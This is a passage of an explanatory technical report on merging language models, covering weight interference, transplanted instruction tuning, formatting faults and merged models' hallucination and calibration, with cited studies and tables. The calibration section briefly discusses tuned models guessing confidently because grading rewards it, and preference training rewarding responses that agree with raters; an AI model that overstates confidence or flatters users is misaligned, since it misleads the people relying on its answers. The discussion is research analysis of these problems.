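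Long training can create such a barrier. Lee and colleagues continued pretraining two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts, and found that their disturbance score grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. After a billion tokens each, merging the two was still harmless. If that trend continued, the score would cross the danger threshold at about 7.5 billion tokens. The team then trained for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Both models improved in their own domain, but the average score of their merge fell 20.3 points below the ancestor's.

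The distance between two models' weights doesn't, on its own, reliably predict whether merging will damage them. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) merged two official versions of Qwen3-4B, an Instruct model that answers directly and a Thinking model that reasons at length first. The distance between their weights was 7.9% of the length of the Instruct model's weight vector, compared with 0.55% and 0.64% for two pairs known to merge well. For a pair with 30 billion parameters, it was 3.8%. None of the averages collapsed, and neither did several deliberately arbitrary mixtures.

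DARE, by contrast, destroyed almost all language ability when applied to the same models. It randomly dropped half of the differences between their weights and doubled the rest, which left each weight wrong by as much as the full change DARE was meant to preserve. A model can tolerate errors of that proportion when the fine-tuning changes are small, but these changes were large. Moving the weights a long way in the direction of training apparently does less harm than adding random errors of the same size.

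Lan and colleagues suggest that mixtures of the two models resemble checkpoints along a training path from one to the other. They acknowledge that this idea has no rigorous mathematical basis and that the developers trained the models differently. A measurement in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests another possible reason. On the paper's index of weight difference, the two 4B models differ by 0.027 from each other but by 0.056 and 0.064 from the pretrained base model. The two models may share much of their later training, which would make them more compatible than two specialists trained separately from the base model.

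### Layers that receive unfamiliar input

Stacking leaves every weight intact, so weights can't cancel or dilute one another, but the stacked layers may not work well together. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in a typical 7B model, and the next layer learned during training to use lists whose numbers have particular patterns and sizes. A layer from another model may produce lists that differ in both respects. Even within a single model, swapping two neighbouring layers lowered performance in preliminary experiments by Akiba and colleagues.

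Each scaling factor in their evolved stacks multiplies the whole list by one number, which is meant to reduce this mismatch. At 13 billion parameters, the hybrid of a weight merge and extra layers solved 34.0% of the Japanese maths problems with scaling and 26.4% without it. The weight merge alone solved 31.2%, so adding the layers without scaling lowered accuracy.

This comparison is imperfect. The scores correspond to 85 and 66 correct answers out of 250, and the two hybrids' stacks also differ, with 21 and 19 billion parameters. A test on the smaller hybrid is easier to interpret. When Akiba and colleagues set every scaling factor in the finished stack to one, performance fell by more than 20 percent.

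Akiba and colleagues also report that scaling fails if one of the parents was fine-tuned for much longer. They suspect that prolonged training may reorder the dimensions of the list, so that a feature a layer should read from position 1 is in position 133 instead, but they give no measurements of this. A single multiplier could not restore the order, because it only makes the whole list larger or smaller. A literal reordering would require units to exchange entire sets of weights, a much bigger change than fine-tuning normally makes. Gradual drift in what each position represents seems more likely, and would cause the same kind of mismatch.

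### When refusal displaced classification

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (July 2026), Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues studied how one ability can displace another. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. They trained one to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, using about 9,000 examples from the CARES dataset. They trained the other to refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), using about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak. They then merged the two using four methods, giving each model equal weight.

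The table gives the percentage of correct harm ratings and the percentage of jailbreak prompts refused. The last two columns come from a second run, in which the refusal model also had only 9,000 examples.

| Model | Ratings, all data | Refusals, all data | Ratings, matched data | Refusals, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
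| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

In the first run, refusal survived every merge, but rating accuracy fell from 77.0% to at most 12.9%. The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011 (−1 means opposite directions and 1 means identical ones), but the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the larger changes overwhelmed the smaller ones. Where the two parents' changes had opposite signs, the refusal parent's change prevailed in 73.5% of cases. They add that trimming in TIES also favours the larger update, but this is doubtful because TIES ranks each parent's changes separately.

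The matched run tests this explanation, with mixed results. When the refusal model was trained on less data, the share of its changes above 0.002 fell about fortyfold. DARE with TIES then reversed its earlier result, recovering some rating accuracy and losing most of its refusals, as the explanation predicts. Under the other three methods, rating accuracy didn't recover, and under linear averaging it fell slightly. Choudhary and colleagues still read the run as causal support for their account, but they note that the refusal model trained on less data was also weaker at refusing to begin with. They left a more direct test, scaling both task vectors to the same length before merging, to future work.

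Dilution could explain the linear result just as well. An equal average halves the rating model's changes whatever the other parent contains, and half may not be enough to make the model produce ratings. Averaging the rating model with the original Gemma would test this. If that average also produced no ratings, the refusal model's large changes would not be needed to explain the loss.

The scores don't quite establish the claim in the study's title that refusal overwrites "recognition". Random guessing among four levels would be right 25% of the time, so a score of 0.6% probably means that the model seldom gave a usable rating. Gemma scored 0.3% before any fine-tuning. A merged model that refuses a dangerous prompt gets no credit, even if it could have judged the harm correctly. The merged models certainly stopped rating most prompts, but they may or may not have lost the ability to tell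 how harmful a prompt is.

Choudhary and colleagues also identified which of the model's 104 attention heads, the parts that relate each word to earlier ones, were necessary for each task. Linear averaging preserved the role of 14 of the 17 heads that only the refusal parent needed, but only 13 of the 30 that only the rating parent needed. Every merged model still depended on about half or more of the rating parent's necessary heads, yet none could do the rating task. Checking whether the right heads were still in use would therefore have missed the failure. These results come from one pair of one-billion-parameter models, and larger models might balance two such skills better.

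### Multi-step reasoning in merged models

Most of the direct evidence on chains of reasoning comes from mixing Instruct and Thinking models. Wu and colleagues averaged the same two 4B models that Lan's team used, in different proportions. They tested competition maths (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA) and how well the models follow explicit instructions about form (IFEval). The Thinking model normally places a marker between its reasoning and its final answer, and the last column gives the share of IFEval responses that contain it.

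| Share of Thinking model | AIME | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per IFEval response | With marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 46.6 | 41.3 | 83.5 | 1,174 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 48.9 | 79.7 | 4,933 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 61.3 | 70.2 | 6,492 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 2,932 | 69.9% |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 85.9 | 1,445 | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 66.2 | 86.9 | 1,556 | 99.9% |
| 1 (Thinking) | 80.4 | 65.8 | 86.6 | 2,091 | 100% |

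In these averaged models, accuracy in maths and science rose with the Thinking model's share, and the mixture with a 0.8 share matched or slightly beat its better parent. But the intermediate mixtures scored well below both parents on IFEval, which tests instruction following. At a 0.4 share, the model wrote more than five times as much as the Instruct model but almost never marked where its reasoning ended. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that limit the length of the answer. Unmarked reasoning may also end up in the answer and break other instructions about its form.

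Lan and colleagues saw similar faults in their mixtures, including stray reasoning markers and responses that combined two styles. Creative writing scores fell at some merge weights, but human evaluators found no loss in writing quality. In their tests, maths accuracy rose steeply at merge weights of about 0.6 to 0.7, with the rise coming at higher weights on harder benchmarks. A small difference in merge weight can therefore determine whether a merged model reasons well or poorly.

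Other recipes did worse with the same parents. Wu and colleagues tried task arithmetic with Qwen3-4B, an earlier model in the series, as the common ancestor. The merge scored 39.0 on IFEval, less than half of either parent's score. On GPQA, it was less accurate than the Thinking model and generated 22,042 tokens per question, more than twice as many. Using the pretrained base model as the ancestor instead raised the IFEval score to 76.3. By Wu's index, neither parent is appreciably closer to Qwen3-4B than to the base model, so Qwen3-4B may not be their ancestor.

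Mixing only the early layers seemed to disrupt the model's chain of thought. Wu and colleagues moved the first 12 of the Instruct model's 36 layers most of the way towards the Thinking model and left the rest unchanged. On AIME, accuracy fell to 42.5%, below both parents. Responses grew from 15,097 tokens to 32,151, longer than either parent's, which suggests that many wandered or never finished. Changing the last 24 layers instead gave 69.5% accuracy, with shorter responses than the Instruct model's. The failed version resembles a stack because its unmodified later layers received the output of altered early ones.

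Average scores can hide faults of this kind. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata compared six merging methods on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only task arithmetic reliably improved on both the starting model and the individual checkpoints, usually by less than 1%. TIES stayed close to the starting model, even though it was designed to reduce interference. The sixteen benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, and the researchers ran them without chat templates, so the results give little evidence of whether the merged models could sustain a written argument to its end.

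### What would happen with fully aligned parents

All four mechanisms would still operate even if every parent model had thorough instruction tuning and alignment training. This training also changes weights, and a merge can cancel, dilute or swamp those changes like any others. Stacking would still give layers input unlike what they were trained on.

Experiments with tuned parents support this. When Lee and colleagues repeated their 7B merge with the instruction-tuned maths and coding models, task arithmetic scored 47.8 on GSM8K, up from 22.0 for the untuned pair but still 35 points below the ancestor. The equivalent merge at 1.5 billion parameters scored 4.6 and solved none of the programming problems in two tests. Choudhary's merges lost the rating skill even though both parents came from an instruction-tuned model, and the Qwen3 mixtures confused two styles of answering that their parents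 each handled well.

Parent models that share the same tuning should agree more, but agreement doesn't guarantee a good merge. Lee and colleagues merged Tülu 3 8B with a version of itself that had additional preference training, and the result averaged 64.5, compared with 59.3 for the ancestor. Coder and its instruction-tuned version also agreed almost completely, but their merge collapsed. By the study's measurements, Coder had moved much further from its ancestor than Tülu had.

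The incoherence that Akiba and colleagues observed could therefore have come from merging alone, whether or not the models had enough instruction tuning. Using aligned parent models would remove only one possible cause of incoherent answers.

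## When a merged model keeps or loses the ability to follow instructions

Merging can weaken instruction tuning, but it can also pass it on. Researchers can even take the weight changes from tuning one model and add them to an untuned one. These transfers give the clearest evidence about when the ability to follow instructions survives a merge.

### Transplanting instruction tuning

Suppose a team takes a base model with weights θ₀ and trains it further on Chinese text, which gives θ_C. The new model writes good Chinese but doesn't reliably answer requests. The base model's developer has also released an instruction-tuned version, θ_I. The team adds that version's task vector, θ_I − θ₀, to its own model:

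θ_new = θ_C + (θ_I − θ₀)

In the running example, instruction tuning raises the base weight from 0.50 to 0.62, a change of 0.12. If training on the Chinese text moves the base weight to 0.45, the transplant gives 0.45 + 0.12 = 0.57. Averaging the two trained models would give 0.535, which keeps only half of each change. The transplant is task arithmetic with λ = 1, so adding the Chinese change to the tuned model produces the same weights.

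What the team really wants is the result of instruction-tuning θ_C itself. The transplant assumes that this tuning would have changed the weights in about the same way as it changed θ₀. Training is a sum of many small steps down the slope of the loss,

τ = −η(g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + …)

where g is the slope at each step and η is the step size. Starting from θ_C shifts every point at which training measures the slope by roughly θ_C − θ₀. If the shift is small, or the loss curves gently, the slopes hardly change and the assumption holds. After a large shift they may point somewhere else entirely. The two models also need the same layers and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into numbered tokens, so that each weight has the same role in both.

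Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Chat Vector* to make chat models in new languages. They trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference in weights between Meta's chat model and its base model. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 translated questions on a 10-point scale. The model with the added weights scored 7.03, compared with 6.13 for ordinary fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese examples, and doing both gave 7.37. Giving Meta's chat model the same Chinese training produced a score of only 6.46, probably because the later training weakened its chat ability. A Korean model scored 6.08 with the added weights, while a fine-tuned version scored 4.15. No human graders checked these scores, so gaps of a few tenths may not mean much.

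The transplant also carried over unwanted behavior from its English source. A second Chinese model answered only 65% of the 80 questions in Chinese, and only 20.9% of a set of safety prompts. It still scored 7.07, so a model can get a good average grade even when it often fails to answer in the user's language.

*ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) both moved the tuning of Llama 3.0 to the newer Llama 3.1 base. The table gives their IFEval scores for the eight-billion-parameter models.

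| Model | Cao and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 40.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 66.2 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 32.3 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base with 3.0 tuning | 72.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 71.5 | 80.5 |

The same merge scores eleven points higher in one study than in the other, probably because the test settings differ, so only scores within the same column can be compared reliably. In both columns, the transplant scores more than twice as high as the base model and slightly higher than Meta's own tuned version. At 70 billion parameters, Cao and colleagues measured a lower score for the transplant (83.9) than for Meta's version (87.7).

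A transplant also carries over the limits of the older tuning. The 8B transplant scored 28.9 on MATH, a set of competition problems, which is close to Llama 3.0 Instruct's 27.6 but far below Llama 3.1 Instruct's 49.7. On API-Bank, a test of tool use, it scored 51.9, while Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 82.1.

Cao and colleagues also trained the Llama 3.1 base on new material and then added instruction tuning. The 8B model correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the material, on which the ordinary Instruct model scored zero, and its IFEval score of 73.9 was no worse than the Instruct model's. However, its score fell from 67.9 to 56.5 on a function-calling test and from 69.5 to 60.4 on HumanEval. The 70B model had smaller losses.

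The same study proposes predicting a transplant's score by adding the old base model's gain from tuning to the new base model's score. This rule accounted for over 99% of the variation across more than 500 measurements, but it works less well for instruction following. For the 8B model in the table, it predicts 32.3 + 66.2 − 40.0 = 58.5, almost 14 points below the actual 72.3. A base model's IFEval score may depend heavily on incidental formatting details, which would make it a poor baseline for the rule.

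Later methods use the same arithmetic to teach a model a new task without damaging its existing tuning. Shadow-FT trains the base version on the task and adds the resulting change to the tuned version, because tuning that version directly is unstable. *GIFT* (2026) also trains the base version, but weights each token in the training text based on how confident the instruction-tuned model is about it. This is meant to make the change fit the tuned model better when the two are merged.

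### When the transplant fails

Lin and colleagues tested how far apart two models can be for fine-tuning changes to transfer between them. They used pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages. Stage 1 of pretraining used general web text, and the much shorter stage 2 used material selected to improve science and maths. The team fine-tuned five checkpoints on the same 220,000 maths examples and transplanted the resulting changes between them. The table shows GSM8K scores for three of the receiving checkpoints. Where the row and column names match, the team tuned that checkpoint directly.

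| Source of the tuning | End of stage 1 | Middle of stage 2 | End of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Early stage 1 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Middle of stage 1 | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| End of stage 1 | 60.4 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Middle of stage 2 | 22.6 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| End of stage 2 | 24.0 | 72.9 | 75.5 |

Tuning from a nearby checkpoint usually helped, but only one transplant in the table beat direct tuning. The final checkpoint scored 77.1% with tuning from the middle of stage 2, compared with 75.5% with direct tuning. For the checkpoint at the end of stage 1, even the best transplant scored 39.8%, more than 20 points below direct tuning. Maths tuning from a distant checkpoint could make a model much worse at maths. The final checkpoint solved 65.5% of the problems on its own but only 19.6% after receiving tuning from early in stage 1.

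Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer needs closely connected models and a receiving model that is already strong. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because transferring the tuning from the end of stage 1 to the middle of stage 2 helped, but the reverse transfer over the same distance had no effect. The stage 2 model had already learned a lot of maths before its tuning, so perhaps the change from tuning contained only final refinements. The experiment used maths examples, and general instruction tuning might tolerate more or less distance.

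Models with different architectures need extra work before their weights can be subtracted. If two releases have different numbers of layers, *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) suggests removing layers from the longer one or repeating the last block of the shorter one.

### How much of the tuning a merge needs

Adding a scaled-down instruction-tuning vector may be enough if the other parent already has some instruction tuning. When Huang and colleagues halved the vector for their second Chinese model, its score dropped from 7.07 to 4.61, although all its answers were now in Chinese. In a version that had already had Chinese instruction tuning, half the vector was just as effective at getting answers in Chinese, and the score stayed at about 7.9. But a Mistral-based model with no instruction tuning scored 7.77 with half a vector, better than its developer's own tuned version,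 so the scale that works varies by model.

Scaling the change beyond its full size also has unpredictable effects. Cao and colleagues scaled it from 0.5 to 1.5 in Llama 3.1 and found fairly flat scores, usually with a peak near 1. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found that instruction following improved as the tuned model's share of a merge with its base model rose towards 1, but that going past 1 ruined the merge. Its experiments mainly used Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, so a setting that is safe for Llama may not be safe for other models.

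Dilution is much less of a risk when the common ancestor is already instruction-tuned, because the tuning is then part of θ₀. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, 2024) supports this, finding that merging works better when the specialists come from models with good zero-shot performance (the ability to do a task from a plain request, without examples) than from models that are only pretrained. Larger models also merged better, and the differences between merging methods became small. *MergeBench*, a 2025 benchmark with instruction following as one of its five domains, tested Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and also found that merging tends to work better on stronger base models.

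Restoring a merged model's ability to follow instructions can reduce its specialist knowledge. Cao and colleagues moved a medical model's tuning to the Llama 3.1 base, where it scored 75.4 on IFEval and 84.4 on anatomy questions. They then combined half of the medical change with half of Meta's general tuning. IFEval rose to 82.3, but anatomy fell to 75.6, barely above the 74.8 that Llama 3.0 Instruct scored with no medical training.

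### The AstroSage merge

The AstroSage 8B team merged a small share of an instruction-tuned model into a model that was already partly tuned. *Achieving GPT-4o level performance in astronomy* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025) reports that they first trained the Llama 3.1 8B base on 3.3 billion tokens of astronomy papers, textbooks and encyclopedia articles, then on two billion tokens of instruction data, including 8.8 million generated question-answer pairs. The resulting model had learned astronomy but was still somewhat weak at long conversations and at following directions about style. The team attributed this to having done much less instruction tuning than Meta, whose effort an academic group could not match.

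They merged their model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at weights of 0.75 and 0.25, using DARE with TIES at full density. At that density, DARE drops no changes at random and TIES drops none for being small. The recipe therefore amounts to a weighted average, except that TIES still removes changes whose sign is opposite to the one it selects for that parameter.

The finished model scored 80.9% on 4,425 multiple-choice astronomy questions, compared with 72.9% for the original Llama 3.1 8B. This gain comes from the whole process, including all the astronomy training. De Haan and colleagues report that merging also improved the astronomy score, but they don't say by how much.

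To find out why merging helped, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of their pre-merge model on unrelated multiple-choice questions with the same answer format. This copy had none of Meta's tuning, yet it scored almost the same as the merged model when the test required structured output. It can't have learned more astronomy from unrelated questions, so the merge had probably improved how the model answered. The test doesn't cover conversation, and a model that learns to format its answers correctly can still lose track of what a user asked three turns earlier.

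Before the merge, the astronomy model scored below Llama 3.1 Instruct on five of six general benchmarks. Merging in a quarter of Meta's tuning recovered much of the loss but left a noticeable gap on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Another team's model, with the same base and general instruction data but no astronomy training, did even worse. This suggests that weaker instruction data caused the gap, rather than the astronomy training.

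In a blind comparison on 15 cosmology questions, three evaluators preferred AstroSage to Llama 3.1 Instruct 73% of the time. The test was too small to show whether they preferred its conversational ability or its knowledge of astronomy, and it didn't include the unmerged version of AstroSage.

### Faults that look like confusion

A fault in how a merged model receives the prompt or presents its answer can muddle the reply even when the model is capable of answering correctly. These faults are usually easier to fix than damaged reasoning, so it makes sense to rule them out first.

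The parents' chat templates often differ, and the merged model usually gets its template from one of them. With the wrong template, a model may copy the template's markers into its reply, ignore the system prompt or continue the user's message instead of answering it. Running the same prompts in each parent's template, and once as plain text, will show whether the format is causing the problem. If the model makes the same mistake in a calculation every time, the template probably isn't the cause. Even a small change to the prompt can matter. Adding a system prompt lowered the score of Huang and colleagues' first transplant from 7.03 to 6.04.

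A chat model ends its reply with a special end-of-turn token that signals the software to stop. Merging with a base model can make the model less likely to produce this token, or the merged model's settings may list the wrong one. The model then gives a sensible answer but keeps going, perhaps inventing the user's next question and answering that too. Viewing the raw output with special tokens visible shows whether the model failed to produce the token or the software missed it. If the first reply is correct up to its natural end, the model's reasoning is fine, but automatic scoring can still mark the response wrong. The evolutionary merging study took the last number in the response as the answer, so a model that solved the problem and then made up another problem would get no credit.

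A model stores a row of weights for each token in its tokenizer's vocabulary. If row 5,000 stands for "cat" in one parent model and "-ing" in the other, averaging the rows blends two unrelated meanings. The merged model will probably produce wrong words, broken characters or gibberish, even in response to a simple greeting, whereas a model with a reasoning failure usually still gives fluent answers to easy prompts. Encoding the same sentence with both tokenizers and comparing the token numbers will reveal a conflict. The chat markers need the same check.

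Huang and colleagues met this problem with Breeze, a Mistral-based Chinese model with a different vocabulary size. They left out the input embedding and output layers and transplanted only the rest. This worked, but it left behind anything that Mistral's tuning had stored in those two layers, which could include what it had learned about special tokens.

**Answer format.** Parent models may have learned different ways to reason, mark the final answer and finish, so a merge may blend them. The evolved Japanese merge ended one answer twice, which was harmless. The Qwen3 mixtures were worse, because some wrote long reasoning without marking where it stopped. Reading a sample of the wrong answers can show whether the correct result appears in an unexpected form. Another check is to add two or three worked examples to the prompt. If the score then recovers, the model probably had the ability but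 not the format, though examples can also help with the problem itself.

A score below chance strongly suggests a problem with answer format. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%, yet the Llama 3.0 8B base model scored 5.1% in tests by Cao and colleagues. Lin and colleagues measured 22.3% for the same model. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the 70B base model also solved only 4.4% of GSM8K, while the 8B one solved 50.3%. The larger model more likely failed to give its answers in the form the scoring expected than was so much worse at school maths. Some of the huge gains from adding instruction tuning are therefore gains in answer formatting, probably including the 70B transplant's rise on GSM8K from 1.3% to 92.3%.

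### When no parent is instruction-tuned

If none of the parents has had instruction tuning, a merge contains nothing to transplant. A weighted merge of three parents can only reach

θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + λ₃τ₃

which allows movement in three directions out of billions. Separate merge weights for each layer allow perhaps a hundred or so, and TIES and DARE can pick which changes to keep, but every change still comes from one of the parents. If all of them learned only to continue text, no setting is likely to produce the particular change that makes a model answer requests.

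Different weight changes can make a model answer questions. Cao and colleagues found that the changes in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and in a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were nearly perpendicular, although training had pushed both models towards answering. An evolutionary search could find the merge of untuned models that responds best, but it would be selecting among the behaviours of base models.

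Those habits can produce quite good test scores. The Llama 3.0 70B base model scored 66.9 on IFEval in the same study, about the same as the tuned 8B model. IFEval checks features such as length and layout, and a large base model has seen many documents in which a request comes before a suitable reply. A merge might preserve this partial ability, or a maths specialist's habit of answering maths problems, but neither is a substitute for general instruction tuning. If a tuned relative of the parents exists and its weights are close enough, developers can transfer its tuning to the merge. Otherwise, the merged model needs its own instruction tuning.

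## Why merged models give false answers

A merged model can follow instructions well and still state falsehoods. Suppose someone asks one when the public library in a small town opened. The library opened in 1931, but the model answers 1927. This could happen for at least four reasons:

1. The merge damaged the knowledge. One parent reliably answers 1931, but interference between the parents' weight changes has erased the fact or made it harder to retrieve.
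2. No parent had the knowledge. The date never appeared in their training text, or appeared too rarely for them to learn it.
3. The model is continuing text instead of answering. Like a base model, it writes a plausible page of local history, in which the date only has to look right.
4. The model is overconfident. It gives a dozen different years similar probabilities, but tuning has taught it to reply with one definite date.

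Instruction tuning can mostly stop a model from continuing text when it should answer, so Akiba and colleagues' warning about factual errors fits that case best. Tuning can't supply a date that no parent model learned, though it could teach the merged model to say that it doesn't know. If the merge only made a fact harder to retrieve, tuning might help the model retrieve it again. Alignment training could reduce overconfidence but often makes it worse.

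Base models also repeat popular myths because their training text contains many of them. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested this with 817 questions in 38 categories. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for humans, and larger models were less truthful than smaller ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that later training has reduced errors of this kind. A merge of base models would lack that improvement.

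### Facts the parents never learned

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, show mathematically that pretraining leads models to invent facts even if the training text contains no errors. They turn the model into a classifier that sorts true statements from false ones. The test set is half true statements and half random errors, and the classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of errors in the model's own output then satisfies

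err ≥ 2·err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_c is the share of the test set that the classifier gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training text each assign to the statements the classifier accepts.

Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. A birthday can't be inferred from a name, so the classifier can only guess about people missing from the training text, and err_c is large for them. If δ is small, the model must produce wrong birthdays. Kalai and colleagues estimate from this that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of all birthday facts wrong.

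A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but a model that always did so would fit its training text poorly. Pretraining discourages this and keeps the miscalibration δ small. If δ were large, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. This argument doesn't apply to a merged model, because merging doesn't train the weights to a minimum. Even two well-calibrated base models could therefore produce a badly calibrated merge.

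A merged model can combine what its parents learned separately, such as medicine from one and astronomy from another. But parents that share a pretrained checkpoint share most of its gaps in knowledge, and fine-tuning is a risky way to fill them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S base model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, recording its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They labelled a fact unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on question-answer pairs with different proportions of unknown facts.

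The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped early, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. With longer training, learning them damaged the model's existing knowledge. After 50 passes through a set made up entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on new questions was 25.8%, compared with 37.5% when training stopped early. On questions the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

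Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to these results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k and u are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown examples the model has already learned. For a set with half of each, learning only the known half predicts an accuracy of about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well brings it down to 36.4%. The study uses wrong answers to short questions as a stand-in for hallucination, so it doesn't measure false claims in longer text.

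In the same study, the best training examples were facts that the model sometimes got right. Tuning on them gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. If merging has made a model's recall of some facts unreliable, tuning on those facts might therefore help. Developers would have to test the merged model itself to find them, since a fact that one parent reliably gets right may be lost in the merge. This is only a reasonable guess, because Gekhman and colleagues did not study merging.

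*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work showing that when fine-tuned models lack the knowledge to answer a question, they imitate the style of the answers in the unfamiliar examples they trained on. Training a model to answer such examples with confident dates would therefore encourage it to give confident dates when it doesn't know them, while training it to answer "I don't know" might encourage it to admit ignorance.

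### Confidence and guessing

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. It sorts n answers into groups by confidence, often ten equal ranges, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n)·|accₖ − confₖ|

Group k contains nₖ answers, accₖ is the share of them that are right, and confₖ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and five are right. They all fall in one group, so the ECE is |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.40. If the model gives ten more answers at 60% confidence and six are right, those answers form a second group whose accuracy equals its confidence, and the ECE across all twenty answers falls to 0.20.

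A model that gave the first ten answers at 50% confidence would make the same five mistakes but have an ECE of zero. A low ECE therefore means that people can trust the confidence figures, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes a variant that puts an equal number of answers in each group, so that sparse groups don't distort the result.

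A model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to its answer or by a figure it states when asked. Stated confidence can be very unreliable. In *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of short questions about different cultures, most models were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they reported over 90% confidence. *MSQA* describes only GPT-5.2-high as reasonably calibrated, and even that model had an ECE of 0.341 on the scale used here.

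Tuning seems to cause much of this overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart showing that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning. They blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Human preferences may add to the problem. According to the review in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), raters prefer responses that agree with them, and training on their judgements rewards such responses.

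Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

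The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that counts unattempted questions separately from wrong answers (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). It reports that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy alone, but if each error lost a point, it would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

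Choosing merges by accuracy has the same problem. The scoring rule in the evolutionary merging study gave no credit for saying "I don't know", so the search would favour a merge that sometimes guessed correctly over one that admitted it didn't know. A penalty for wrong answers would fix this without changing the search algorithm.

### Moving a tuned model back towards its base

If tuning makes models overconfident, merging a tuned model with its base might reduce that overconfidence. Hu and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, tested this in October 2025 with Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They merged each official tuned model with its base, mainly by SLERP, varying λ from 0 (all base) to 1 (all tuned) in steps of 0.1. Linear averaging and DARE with TIES gave similar results. They use "instruction-tuned" to cover all training after pretraining,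 so the study can't show whether instruction tuning or preference training inflated confidence more.

Tuning badly damaged calibration in all seven Gemma and Qwen pairs tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions with up to ten options. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.02 to 0.07 in the base models and 0.33 to 0.66 in the tuned versions. Accuracy changed by three points at most, up in some models and down in others. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 42.4% to 39.8%, while ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53. If the tuned model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93% (0.40 + 0.53). This agrees with the study's measurements on GPQA, where tuning raised average confidence from around 40% to over 90%.

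The table shows accuracy and ECE for some of the SLERP merges, along with their IFEval scores for following instructions.

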